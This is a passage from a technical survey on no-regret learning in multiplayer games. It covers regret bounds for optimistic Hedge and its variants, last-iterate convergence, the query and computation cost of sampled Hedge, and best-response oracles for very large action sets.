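Regret ≤ (ln k)/η + 0.5625 · (n − 1)² · η³T.

The two terms balance when η shrinks like T^(−1/4). Each player's regret then grows like T^(1/4), and the CCE gap of average play shrinks like T^(−3/4).

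When we add up the inequality over all players with η = 1/(2(n − 1)), the credits cancel the charges, leaving a total regret of about 2n(n − 1) ln k, or 830 for ten players with 100 actions each. The price-of-anarchy bound for smooth games depends on this total, so average welfare approaches its guaranteed level at a rate of 1/T.

A bound on the players' total regret doesn't bound each player's regret, because regret can be negative. If one player does far better than any fixed action would have, with a regret of −10,000, the others' regrets can total as much as 10,830. The CCE gap depends on the largest individual regret, so bounding the gap requires a separate argument.

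Chen and Peng improved the two-player regret bound from T^(1/4) to T^(1/6). Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich (2021), in *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games*, then proved a bound of order n · log k · (log T)⁴ for any number of players. Their proof uses the change in payoffs between rounds, the change in that change, and so on. Under optimistic Hedge with a small step size η, these differences shrink as their order increases, up to an order that depends on η. A sequence with tiny high-order differences can oscillate quickly only if the oscillations are also tiny.

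Ha (2026), in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, sharpened these estimates. For any constant η up to about 1/√n,

Regret ≤ (ln k)/η + C + C · ηT · exp(−c/(√n · η)),

where C and c are fixed constants. With η proportional to 1/(√n log T), the exponential factor is about 1/T or less, so the last term stays bounded. The total is then of order √n · log k · log T.

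A second paper, Ha's *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026), removed T from the regret bound. For every number of players and actions, there is a step size below which regret never exceeds a constant. The proof relies on a finiteness theorem that Jacques Frisch published in 1967. The theorem shows that the constant exists but gives no way to compute it, so the constant could be enormous, as it is with three or more players.

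### Two players are safe, three are not

Dagan, Eisen and colleagues determined how the constant depends on the size of the game. With two players, each player's regret stays below (ln k)/η + η in every round if η is at most c/k, where c is a fixed constant. At η = c/k, the bound is of order k log k.

The proof first assumes that player 2's payoffs stay fixed for a while. Player 2's weights then grow exponentially, each at its own constant rate, and player 1's payoffs are ratios of sums of k exponentials. A theorem of Peter Borwein and Tamás Erdélyi shows that such sums can't change quickly relative to their size. Player 2's payoffs actually do change, but only when player 1 changes strategy. Player 1 does so only when the payoffs of player 1's actions differ, and these are the rounds in which player 1 gets the credit in the inequality. The credit therefore offsets the error from treating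 player 2's payoffs as fixed.

A third player breaks this argument, because players 2 and 3 can keep each other moving without earning player 1 any credit. For three players with sufficiently many actions, and any step size up to a fixed constant, Dagan, Eisen and colleagues construct a game in which some player's regret eventually exceeds 2^(ck), for some constant c > 0. There are two cases:

- **Tiny steps, below about k/2^(k/8) times a constant.** Learning is so slow that regret reaches roughly (ln k)/η even if payoffs never change.
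- **Larger steps.** Some game makes one player's regret grow linearly in T, so the CCE gap stops shrinking.

With n players, the exponent grows in proportion to nk.

The linear regret comes from oscillations that are too fast for the forecast to track. If a player's payoffs go through a small cycle every P rounds, regret per round changes roughly in proportion to 1/2 − cos(2π/P). Cycles shorter than six rounds therefore raise regret. Longer cycles lower it, because the latest payoffs are still a good guide to the next ones.

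Suppose the payoff advantage of action A over action B cycles through 1, 0, −1, 0. With η = 0.1, a player who starts with even odds chooses A with probability 0.5 in the round when A is better and 0.525 two rounds later, when A is worse. Compared with always playing either action, the player loses 0.025 every four rounds, a regret of about 6 per thousand rounds. Plain Hedge with the same step size would lose the same amount, so the forecast doesn't reduce regret here.

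With small steps, two players can't produce such a fast cycle directly, because each cycle takes at least on the order of 1/η rounds. The construction therefore speeds up the cycle in stages. Players 1 and 2 ignore player 3, and their actions come in blocks of eight. The first block cycles slowly. Within a block, opposite actions take turns being likely, so certain sums of their probabilities cycle twice each time the block cycles once. The payoffs of the next block depend on these sums, so that block cycles twice as fast. After about log₂(1/η) blocks the period is four rounds, and player 3's payoffs follow the last block. For η = 0.001 this takes roughly ten blocks, or 80 actions.

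Each of these games is built for a particular step size, and Dagan, Eisen and colleagues had to adjust the payoffs so that players who start with equal probabilities end up in the cycle. Not every nearby starting point leads to it. The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show how often such cycles occur.

Linear regret at a fixed step size is compatible with the log T bound, because that bound uses a smaller step size for longer runs. If η stays fixed, the last term in Ha's inequality grows linearly in T, but its coefficient is very small when η is small. Dividing by T shows that if the CCE gap stalls, it does so at or below about Cη · exp(−c/(√n · η)). The linear regret may therefore never matter when only moderate accuracy is needed.

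The constant bound for plain optimistic Hedge is useless in large games, because ruling out linear regret with three players requires a step size η exponentially small in k, which makes (ln k)/η exponentially large. The log T bound is better at any realistic number of rounds.

### Repairs

Several variants avoid the exponential constant. In *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina, 2025), players run optimistic Hedge but take smaller steps when their regret is very negative, meaning that they are doing much better than any fixed action. This limits how much one player's negative regret can offset other players' positive regret, and each player's regret is of order n · (log k)² · log T. Players have to solve a small optimisation problem every round to find the step size.

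Two independent papers then removed T from the bound by using higher-order forecasts. Optimistic Hedge uses the latest payoffs as its forecast of the next ones, while a higher-order forecast also extrapolates their trend, the change in that trend, and so on. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (2026) gives a bound of order n²¹ · (log k)⁴. *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) gives one of order n³ · (log k)². With ten players, the factor that depends on n is 10²¹ in the first bound and 1,000 in the second.

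Higher-order forecasts turned out to be unnecessary. In *multiplicative optimism*, which Soleymani and Piliouras (2026) introduced in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, players use a form of regret matching with a one-round forecast. They keep a running score for each action, as in regret matching, and turn it into a positive weight. The latest payoffs then adjust this weight by a factor, whereas optimistic Hedge adds them to the running total. With η = 1/(32√n), each player's regret is at most

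96 · √n · (2 + ln k)

in every round. The work per update is proportional to k, as for Hedge.

Ha and Luo (2026), in *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, keep the optimistic Hedge update and change only the step size. After each round, a player computes the *soft regret*

Sₜ = (1/ηₜ) · ln[(Σ exp(ηₜVₜ(a)))/k] − (total payoff earned so far)

and sets the next step size by

1/ηₜ₊₁ = √(β² + (Sₜ/Λ)²), where β = 128√n and Λ = 16(1 + ln k).

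The step size shrinks when soft regret moves far from zero in either direction. For ten players with 100 actions each, it starts at 0.0025 and falls by 29% when soft regret reaches about ±36,000. With n players and k actions each, every player's regret is at most 5,120 · √n · ln k in every round.

This rule wouldn't work with ordinary regret in place of soft regret. Hedge always leaves some probability on bad actions, which raises ordinary regret. That would shrink the steps, and smaller steps would keep the bad actions in play for longer. Ha and Luo prove that regret can then grow linearly. In simulations, their method, which uses soft regret, kept regret far below that of optimistic Hedge with a fixed step size of 4. The regret of optimistic Hedge levelled off at values that grew exponentially with the number of players and actions.

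Both methods also guarantee regret of order √(T log k) against arbitrary opponents, but multiplicative optimism needs an extra rule that lowers the step size when the opponents turn out to be unpredictable.

All these results assume that players see exact expected payoffs. Sampled payoffs add noise to the forecast, as the next section explains.

### When the guarantees start to pay off

A better rate in T doesn't help if the constant in front of it is too large. Dagan, Eisen and colleagues give explicit constants for their version of the logarithmic bound. With η = 1/(8704 · √n · log₂ T), regret is at most (ln k)/η plus a negligible term. The table compares the guarantees for ten players with 100 actions each. The T^(1/4) row is calculated from the 2015 inequality above.

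| Method and source of the bound | Regret bound | Beats plain Hedge's bound after | Rounds for a CCE gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Hedge | 1.52 · √T | – | 2.3 million |
| Optimistic Hedge (inequality of Syrgkanis and colleagues) | 14.3 · T^(1/4) | 8,000 rounds | 350,000 |
| Optimistic Hedge (Dagan, Eisen and colleagues) | 127,000 · log₂ T | 13 trillion rounds | 4 billion |
| Adaptive steps (Ha and Luo) | 74,600 | 2.4 billion rounds | 75 million |
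| Multiplicative optimism (Soleymani and Piliouras) | 2,005 | 1.7 million rounds | 2 million |

The logarithmic bound becomes tighter than plain Hedge's only after about 10¹³ rounds, when both guarantee a gap of about 0.0000004. The 2021 bound is probably worse still, since Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina note that its hidden constants are extremely large. For ordinary purposes, the T^(1/4) bound for optimistic Hedge is the most useful one in the table. The bound for multiplicative optimism becomes tighter than that one only after about 380 million rounds.

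These are upper limits, and actual runs may be much faster. But the step size in the logarithmic bound is too small for practical use. For a run of a million rounds, it is about 0.0000018. If one of 100 actions always had a payoff of 1 and the rest always had a payoff of 0, a player would choose the best action with a probability of only 6% after the million rounds. Plain Hedge with its own best step size would pass 50% after about 760 rounds.

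For a million rounds, the 2015 inequality guarantees a CCE gap of at most 0.00045 with step size η ≈ 0.0135, compared with 0.0015 for plain Hedge. Players can also try larger steps and compute the gap as they go. They lose the advance guarantee of speed, but the computed gap is still a valid measure of the result.

In two-player zero-sum games, the proven advantage is much larger. The total regret bound applies directly because the two players' regrets add up to T times the sum of the most each could gain by deviating from the average strategies. With 100 actions each and η = 1/2, optimistic Hedge is guaranteed to bring this sum down to 0.01 within about 1,850 rounds, while the bound for plain Hedge guarantees this only after 92,000. According to *Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (2021), optimistic methods with adaptive step sizes also keep each player's regret bounded in variationally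 stable games, a broader class that includes zero-sum games.

### Where the last iterate converges

In two-player zero-sum games, the strategies themselves converge under optimistic Hedge, as they do in matching pennies. Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved this in 2019 for games with a single equilibrium. Orabona removed that condition and extended the result to all smooth saddle-point problems in which one player minimises a convex function and the other maximises a concave one. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the strategies converge for any constant η below 1/3. The key step of the proof, which Orabona found with help from ChatGPT, shows that play can slow down near the edge of the strategy space only if it is near an equilibrium. The theorem gives no rate of convergence.

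In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) proved a convergence rate for harmonic games, which can have more than two players. In a harmonic game, each action has a positive weight, and at every joint action the weighted sum of all players' gains from every possible switch is zero. Every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all actions is harmonic.

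If the game also meets a mild regularity condition and η is small enough, the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as a constant times exp(−γη²t), where γ depends on the game. Plain Hedge moves away from equilibrium at a geometric rate in harmonic games made up of two-player interactions.

Optimistic Hedge can fail to converge even when players have conflicting interests. Jordan's three-player matching game isn't harmonic, because all three players would gain by switching when everyone fails. With η = 0.1, small deviations from its mixed equilibrium typically grow by 2.5% per round under optimistic Hedge, compared with 2.6% under plain Hedge. The forecast corrects for the effect of moving in discrete steps, which is the only reason plain Hedge spirals outward in matching pennies, but in Jordan's game the players' incentives themselves push play away from the equilibrium.

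### Why convergence can be arbitrarily slow

Even among zero-sum games with two actions per player, no single convergence rate for the current strategies holds in every game. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024) proved that for every T, there is such a game in which some player could still gain at least a fixed amount, independent of T, by switching strategies in round T.

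The slow cases have equilibria in which some action has a very small probability. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) show in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that if δ is the smallest probability in the equilibrium, the number of rounds needed grows roughly like exp(1/δ). Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 rounds for δ = 0.1 and 485 million for δ = 0.05. They also prove that this dependence on δ can't be improved.

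The cause is the same inertia that slowed Hedge in potential games. When an action's probability is close to zero, the forecast corrects play very little, so the spiral barely narrows. If the equilibrium is near the edge of the strategy space, play spends many rounds with some action's probability close to zero.

The best round so far can have a much smaller Nash gap than the last one. For zero-sum games with two actions per player, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the smallest Nash gap within T rounds shrinks about as fast as 1/√T for any δ. Players who compute the Nash gap in every round can therefore keep the best strategies found so far. These strategies may still be far from the equilibrium probabilities, even though neither player could gain much by deviating.

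### Playing the average

Average strategies converge quickly in zero-sum games, so another way to get a good last iterate is to play the averages. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, found a simple way to do this while the underlying algorithm runs as before. In round t, each player does the following:

1. Get the next strategy xₜ from optimistic Hedge, without playing it.
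2. Play the average of x₁, …, xₜ.
3. Observe the payoff vector wₜ against the opponents' averages.
4. Compute vₜ = t · wₜ − (v₁ + … + vₜ₋₁) and pass it to optimistic Hedge.

Step 4 recovers the payoffs the player would have faced if everyone had played their hidden strategies. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies has a hidden strategy of heads with probability 0.8 in round 1 and 0.4 in round 2. The opponent actually plays heads with probability 0.8 in round 1 and the average, 0.6, in round 2. A player who wants to match sees a payoff of 0.6 for heads in round 2 and computes 2 · 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4, which is the payoff for heads against the hidden strategy in that round.

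The strategies played in round T are thus the averages that optimistic Hedge would have produced. In zero-sum games made up of two-player interactions, with η up to 1/(2(n − 1)), they form an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε at most n(ln k)/(ηT). For two players with 100 actions each and η = 1/2, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 1,850 rounds, even if some equilibrium probabilities are tiny. The guarantee holds in every round, so players don't need to decide in advance when to stop.

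The calculation in step 4 requires all players to follow the procedure. It also requires payoffs against average strategies to equal average payoffs, which is always true with two players or when a game consists of two-player interactions. In other games with three or more players, this is generally false because multiplying the players' average strategies together changes the payoffs from fixed actions. Even with two players, the averages may not approach a Nash equilibrium if the game isn't zero-sum.

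## The cost of a round when there are many players

The faster rates for optimistic Hedge are measured in rounds and assume that players know their expected payoffs exactly. With many players, computing those payoffs can take far more computation than everything else in the run. Sampling reduces the computation per round from exponential to linear in the number of players, but it also removes most of the speedup from forecasting.

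### Counting payoff evaluations

We count one evaluation for each player's payoff at each joint action. With n = 10 players and k = 10 actions each, the counts are:

- **Full payoff table:** n · kⁿ = 10¹¹ entries.
- **Best responses of all players to one joint action:** nk = 100 evaluations.
- **One exact round of Hedge:** 10¹¹ evaluations, because each of the nk expected payoffs is an average over kⁿ⁻¹ = 10⁹ combinations of the other players' actions.

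An exact round of Hedge therefore goes through the whole table. At a billion evaluations per second, a round takes 100 seconds, and the 11,500 rounds that guarantee a CCE gap of 0.01 take 13 days. With 20 players, a single round would take about 63,000 years, while a sweep of best responses would need only 200 evaluations.

Hedge's update itself takes only nk multiplications. Sampling makes the payoffs quick to compute too, because Hedge players then respond to a single joint action, as best-responding players do.

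### Sampled Hedge

Goldberg and Roth (2013), in *Bounds for the Query Complexity of Approximate Equilibria*, analyse the following version of Hedge.

1. Each player draws one action from their current mixed strategy. Together, the draws form a joint action a.
2. For every player i and action b, compute uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ). This takes nk evaluations.
3. Each player updates as usual, with these k numbers in place of the expected payoffs.
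4. Store a and start the next round. After T rounds, the output puts probability 1/T on each stored joint action.

One draw can be misleading. In the first round of the link game, the exact expected costs are 3.5 on A and 7 on B. But if four players happen to draw A, the two on B see costs of 5 on A and 4 on B, so they shift towards B.

Such errors do little harm over many rounds, because Hedge's regret bound holds for any sequence of payoffs, including one that depends on luck. The output contains the player's draws instead of the mixed strategies, so we only have to add the player's bad luck in drawing. That luck averages zero in each round, because players draw independently, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits it to the sampling term mentioned earlier. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

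CCE gap ≤ √(ln k / (2T)) + √(ln(n/δ) / (2T)),

which falls to ε after

T = (√(ln k) + √(ln(n/δ)))² / (2ε²) rounds.

For ten players with ten actions, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this comes to 86,000 rounds and 8.6 million evaluations. Exact Hedge needs about a seventh as many rounds, but each round takes a billion times as many evaluations.

Goldberg and Roth's lower bound on the probability of success is 1 − n/k^(1/8), which is positive only when k exceeds n⁸. *Near-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Computing (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria of General-Sum Games* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proves, without this restriction, that on the order of nk/ε² evaluations are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The paper's pseudocode returns each player's average strategy separately, but the output to use is the mixture over rounds. An ordinary computer cannot avoid the factor nk, because if each player has one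 good action whatever the others do, finding all n of them takes on the order of nk evaluations. A quantum computer would need only about n√k/ε^2.5.

The payoffs from step 2 also give the CCE gap of the stored joint actions, so users don't have to rely on the probability bound. If the gap is too large, the players can continue or start again.

In a potential game, best-response dynamics usually needs fewer evaluations. The n/ε bound allows 1,000 moves here, and finding the player with the largest gain before each move brings the total to about 100,000 evaluations. The total for sampled Hedge is 86 times as large. Best-response dynamics also ends at a pure ε-Nash equilibrium. But its total grows like n², while sampled Hedge's grows like n log n, so with these values of k, ε and δ, Hedge's bound is smaller when there are more than about 1,200 players. In a cooperative game, best-response dynamics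 needs at most about 10,000 evaluations, and its bound stays below Hedge's for any number of players.

### Sharing samples between players

Sometimes a single query of a joint action reveals every player's payoff, as when a simulator runs a whole traffic network. For games with n players and two actions each, Goldberg and Roth use such queries to find an approximate CCE, and the number of queries grows only as log n.

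In each round, the players draw a batch of joint actions from their current strategies. Each player averages their payoffs separately over the draws in which they chose A and those in which they chose B. Because players draw independently, the other players' actions have the same distribution in both groups, so the two averages estimate the expected payoffs of A and B. All players use the same batch, and its size only has to grow like log n to make all 2n estimates accurate. The total number of draws over all rounds is of order (log n)/ε⁵, ignoring smaller factors.

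This works only if both actions appear often enough in the batch. The published algorithm doesn't ensure that, and it would halt with an error in a game where one action is always much worse than the other. Giving every action a small minimum probability fixes this but slightly increases regret.

Goldberg and Roth also prove that any ε below 1/2 requires at least on the order of log n queries. At ε = 1/2 no queries are needed, because a player who flips a fair coin gets at least half the payoff of the better action.

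### What noise does to the fast rates

Matching pennies shows why the guarantees for optimistic Hedge don't hold for sampled payoffs. If both players choose heads with probability close to 1/2, the expected payoffs hardly change between rounds, so the latest ones predict the next ones very well. But the sampled payoffs are 1 for one action and 0 for the other, depending on the opponent's coin, and they swap in about half of all rounds. In the regret inequality for optimistic Hedge, the term added for forecast errors then exceeds the term subtracted by about η/4 per round. The bound becomes (ln k)/η + ηT/4, which is again of order √T and slightly worse than plain Hedge's (ln k)/η + ηT/8.

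Players can reduce the noise by averaging several draws per round. To keep regret of order T^(1/4), they need about √T draws in each round. Reaching a CCE gap of ε then takes on the order of ε^(−4/3) rounds with ε^(−2/3) draws each, or ε^(−2) draws in total. Plain sampled Hedge needs the same order of draws, so forecasting reduces the number of rounds but not the total number of evaluations. Fewer rounds help if many evaluations can run in parallel.

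Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich's proof of their (log T)⁴ bound is more sensitive to errors in the payoffs. It uses high-order differences of the payoffs, and taking a difference of order h can multiply errors by 2ʰ. Li and colleagues calculate that the proof would require errors smaller than any fixed power of 1/T, and so more than polynomially many samples. This rules out the proof technique, but the algorithm might still do better than the proof guarantees.

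Noise can also make optimistic methods unstable. *No-Regret Learning in Games with Noisy Feedback* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2022) studies a two-player game in which one player picks a number θ to minimise θφ and the other picks φ to maximise it. In each round, the players see the slopes of either 3θφ or −θφ, with equal probability. These average to the slopes of θφ, yet the optimistic gradient method diverges, even with shrinking steps.

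The proposed remedy is to use a larger step size for the forecast than for the update. If the noise has a constant size, regret is then of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor. If the noise shrinks in proportion to the slopes, regret is bounded. These results are for games with unbounded continuous actions. In a finite game, sampling noise generally persists while players randomise, and disappears only as play approaches a pure joint action.

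### Games where expected payoffs are cheap

Some games have enough structure that players can compute expected payoffs exactly without going through every combination of actions. They can then use the fast optimistic methods as intended.

In a polymatrix game, a player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from separate two-player games against each of the others. The expected payoff is the sum of the expected payoffs from these games, so a round with n players and k actions each takes n(n − 1)k² steps. For ten players with ten actions each, that is 9,000 steps, compared with 10¹¹ for a general game.

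In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of d neighbours in a network. With n players who have k actions each, a round takes nkᵈ⁺¹ steps, or 100,000 for ten players with ten actions and three neighbours each. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes that the description of such a game grows exponentially with the number of neighbours but only polynomially with the number of players.

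**Congestion games.** A player's cost on a link depends only on how many others use it, so we need the probability of each load, not of each joint action. We can find these probabilities by adding the other players one at a time. If a new player uses the link with probability p, then

new probability of load x = (1 − p) · (old probability of x) + p · (old probability of x − 1).

With ten players and ten parallel links, doing this from scratch for every player and link takes about 5,000 steps per round. If an action uses several links, its expected cost is the sum of the links' expected costs.

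When costs rise linearly, as in the link game, the average load is enough to compute a player's expected cost. If the cost on link A were x² instead of x, we would need the distribution of the load. Suppose five opponents each choose A with probability 1/2. A player on A then shares the link with 2.5 others on average, so the average load, including the player, is 3.5. Squaring that gives 12.25, but the expected cost is 13.5, because squaring makes high loads disproportionately costly.

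All three classes have the polynomial expectation property, which means that an algorithm can compute expected payoffs under independent mixed strategies in time polynomial in the length of the game's description. According to *Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (2026), this property is also enough to compute a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2010) gives an algorithm that computes an exact one, though Li and colleagues note that the number of queries it makes is a high-degree polynomial.

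A short description alone doesn't guarantee this property. Suppose each player sets one variable of a logical formula to true or false, and everyone gets 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. If all players flip fair coins, their expected payoff is the share of assignments that make the formula true, and nobody knows a fast way to compute that share exactly. A few tens of thousands of random samples are still enough to estimate it to within 0.01.

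### How many evaluations any method needs

Sampled Hedge reads a tiny part of the payoff table, but it uses randomness and finds only an approximate equilibrium. *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Hart and Nisan, 2013) shows that, in general games, a method that reads so little of the payoff table needs both the randomness and the approximation. The table below gives the number of queries needed in the worst case as the number of players grows, with two actions per player and a small fixed tolerance for the approximate equilibria.

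| Goal | Randomised methods | Deterministic methods |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate correlated equilibrium | polynomial | exponential |
| Exact correlated equilibrium | exponential | exponential |
| Approximate Nash equilibrium | exponential | exponential |

When each player has two actions, exact coarse correlated equilibria and exact correlated equilibria are the same, so the first two rows apply to both. Exact Hedge is deterministic, so any shortcut for computing its expected payoffs would still take an exponential amount of work in some games.

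For deterministic methods, Hart and Nisan use an adversary who chooses the payoffs during the run. Each player gets 1 for one action and 0 for the other, depending on what the others do. Any 1/2-approximate equilibrium must include a joint action at which at least about a quarter of the players wouldn't want to switch. The adversary answers each query so that fewer players than that would want to stay, and can keep doing so until the method has asked about many neighbouring joint actions, which takes exponentially many queries. The argument fails for randomised methods because an adversary who fixes the payoffs in advance can't predict their random choices.

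In this argument, the work includes the joint actions in the output. Otherwise, "everyone flips a fair coin" would be an answer that takes no work at a tolerance of 1/2. For small enough tolerances, the exponential bound also holds for methods that describe their output more compactly.

For exact equilibria, Hart and Nisan hide the solution at the end of a long random path through the joint actions, and a method can find it only by following the path step by step. The same proof covers tolerances that are exponentially small in n. The payoffs in their games have more digits as n grows, and they leave open whether the result holds with simpler payoffs.

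The polynomial entry in the table is surprising because finding a correlated equilibrium is a linear programming problem. Hart and Nisan show that general linear programs of this size can require on the order of 2ⁿ queries to solve, even approximately.

When each of n players has k actions, one known low-regret procedure takes at most 32nk ln(2nk)/ε² evaluations in expectation, or 170 million in the ten-player example with ε = 0.01. The tolerance ε limits the gain from replacing any one action with another, but the total gain from replacing several actions at once can be up to k times as large. Peng and Rubinstein limit the total gain, using nk · (log nk)^O(1/ε) queries.

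The exact algorithms for structured games are consistent with the table because they query expected payoffs under mixed strategies. In an unstructured game, answering one such query can take kⁿ ordinary queries. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Babichenko, 2013) gives an extreme example in which all payoffs are 0 or 1 and a distribution gives each joint action twice the probability of the one before. A player's exact expected payoff then encodes that player's entire payoff table in binary.

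For Nash equilibria, Babichenko proved that randomised methods need 2^Ω(n) queries even with two actions per player. His result is for well-supported equilibria, in which every action a player ever uses must have an expected payoff within ε of the best. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) extended it to ordinary ε-Nash equilibria. The explicit constants are very weak. Babichenko's proof with two actions gives a bound of about 2^(n/22,170) for ε = 1/14,000,000, which is only two queries for 22,170 players. The theorem describes how the number of queries grows with the number of players, but it gives little information about games with ten players or even a thousand.

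Structure in a game can also reduce the number of queries. For games that take p bits to describe, Goldberg and Roth find a well-supported ε-Nash equilibrium with a number of queries of order nkp(log p)/ε. They keep a list of all games consistent with the answers so far and use the median payoffs to form a guess of the true game. They then compute an equilibrium of the guessed game and test it on sampled joint actions. Any answer that contradicts the guess eliminates at least half the list. However, the computation between queries can still be intractable. Babichenko reports a proof by Rubinstein that finding approximate well-supported equilibria is PPAD-hard even in games with pairwise interactions on a network.

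Checking a Nash equilibrium is much easier than finding one if a small error is acceptable. Averaging each player's k payoffs over joint actions drawn from the final strategies gives an estimate of the Nash gap of Hedge's last iterate. In the ten-player example, about 200,000 draws give the gap to within 0.01 with 99% probability. That takes 20 million evaluations, more than twice as many as the whole run of sampled Hedge.

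### Storing the result

Writing out a distribution over all joint actions would take 10¹⁰ probabilities in the ten-player example. Exact Hedge needs to store only the players' mixed strategies from each round, which takes Tnk numbers, or 1.15 million. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) gives its CCEs in this form, as an average of T distributions in which players draw their actions independently. Sampled Hedge stores one action per player per round, and the 860,000 actions fit into half a megabyte.

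During the run, players should store the list of past draws, as Li and colleagues do, rather than a count for every combination of the others' actions, which would take a billion counters per player.

The output can be much smaller. In 2007, Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi showed that there is always an exact correlated equilibrium with at most 1 + nk(k − 1) joint actions, which is 901 in the ten-player example. For a CCE, the same argument gives 1 + nk, or 101. After a run of sampled Hedge, a linear program can choose new weights for the stored joint actions to make the CCE gap as small as possible. At least one optimal solution uses at most 101 of these joint actions, with a gap no larger than before. Setting up the program requires storing the payoffs from step 2 as well, about 8.6 million numbers.

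*Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues, 2026) shows that in two-player games with many actions, an approximate correlated equilibrium requires on the order of (ln k)²/ε⁴ joint actions in the worst case, compared with (ln k)/ε² for an approximate CCE. This holds even for zero-sum games, as long as k is large enough relative to 1/ε. A record of play that is long enough to establish an approximate CCE can therefore be too short to establish an approximate correlated equilibrium.

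### Parallel work and communication

All 100 evaluations in a round of sampled Hedge can run in parallel, and so can the 100 that identify the player with the largest gain in best-response dynamics. With 100 processors, the bounds in the ten-player example are 86,000 steps for sampled Hedge and about 1,000 for best-response dynamics in a potential game. Unlike best-response dynamics, Hedge doesn't require the players to agree on who moves next.

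If the players run on separate machines, each player in sampled Hedge announces the action they drew and evaluates their own payoffs privately. The announcements take n log₂ k bits per round in total, which is about 33 bits in the example, or 360 kilobytes over the whole run. In exact Hedge, each player must send k probabilities per round. In best-response dynamics, announcing a move takes only about seven bits, but the largest-gain rule also requires all players to report how much they could gain.

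*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* proves that the exponential lower bound on communication mentioned earlier holds for approximate Nash equilibria even if a small fixed fraction of the players may do anything.

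## Players with too many actions to list

The number of rounds Hedge needs grows only with ln k, but every round updates all k weights, and k can be enormous. A driver who crosses a grid of 20 by 20 blocks, heading only east or south, has about 138 billion possible routes. Hedge reaches a CCE gap of 0.01 within about 128,000 rounds, but each driver would have to update 138 billion weights in each round. Finding the quickest route takes far less computation, because a shortest-path algorithm only has to process each of the grid's 840 street segments once.

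A best-response oracle is a subroutine that returns a player's best action without listing all the actions, as the shortest-path algorithm does here. Best-response dynamics needs only this oracle, but Hedge also depends on how good all the other actions are, so it is less obvious how an oracle could help.

### What exact best responses can do

Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, asked how quickly a player with such an oracle can reach low regret. In one step, their player can either look up the payoff of a single action or ask the oracle for the best action against any list of opponents' actions with probabilities attached. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reaching an average regret of ε takes about k/ε² steps without the oracle and about √k/ε² steps with it. No method can improve on √k by more than logarithmic factors. For the 138 billion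 routes, √k is about 371,000.

The simplest way to use the oracle is to play the action with the highest total payoff so far. This is fictitious play, and it can fail badly. Suppose action A gives 0.5 points in round 1 and action B gives 0. After that, B gives 1 point in even rounds, A gives 1 point in odd rounds, and the other action gives 0. The leader is always the action that is about to give 0, so the player earns nothing from round 2 on, while always playing A or always playing B would have earned about half a point per round.

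Running Hedge on all past leaders would fix this example, which has only two. In general, though, there can be as many leaders as actions. Hazan and Koren therefore combine two procedures:

1. Draw about 2√k · ln T actions at random and run a version of Hedge on them.
2. Ask the oracle for the leader after every round and run versions of Hedge on short lists of recent leaders.
3. Use Hedge once more to decide which of these two procedures to follow.

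To see why this works, we can rank the actions by the last round in which each leads. The random sample very probably contains one of the top √k. Until that action leads for the last time, the first procedure keeps up with the leader. After that, at most √k different actions ever lead, and the second procedure can handle that many. Each round takes little computation because each version of Hedge updates the weight of only one randomly chosen action. This makes learning noisier, so the player needs more rounds than with ordinary Hedge.

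The constants in the proven bound for Hazan and Koren's method are large. For a zero-sum game with a tolerance of 0.01 and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is better than that of sampled Hedge only if each player has more than about 200 billion actions, even if we count each round of the method as a single step.

The lower bound comes from a search problem that David Aldous studied in 1983. Each corner of a d-dimensional cube has a height, and only one corner, the peak, is higher than all its neighbours. Finding out whether the peak's height is odd or even takes 2^(d/2) look-ups, up to factors polynomial in d. Hazan and Koren turn this into a game in which two players each choose one of the k = 2ᵈ corners and the higher corner wins. If both choose the peak, the payoff depends on whether its height is odd or even, so estimating the game's value solves Aldous's problem.

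Suppose a player asks for a best response to a list of corners that doesn't include the peak. The highest of all the listed corners' neighbours beats every corner on the list, so it is a correct answer, and the oracle can find it by checking only neighbours. Each call then moves the player just one step uphill. The peak would also have been a correct answer and would have ended the search at once, so the lower bound depends on the oracle returning an unhelpful response when others are equally good.

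### Follow the perturbed leader

Random bonuses can stop the player from chasing the leader. James Hannan introduced the idea in 1957, and Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala developed it in 2005 into a method now known as follow the perturbed leader:

1. Draw a bonus r(a) for every action a from an exponential distribution with mean 1/η.
2. In each round, play the action with the largest Vₜ(a) + r(a), where Vₜ(a) is its total payoff so far.

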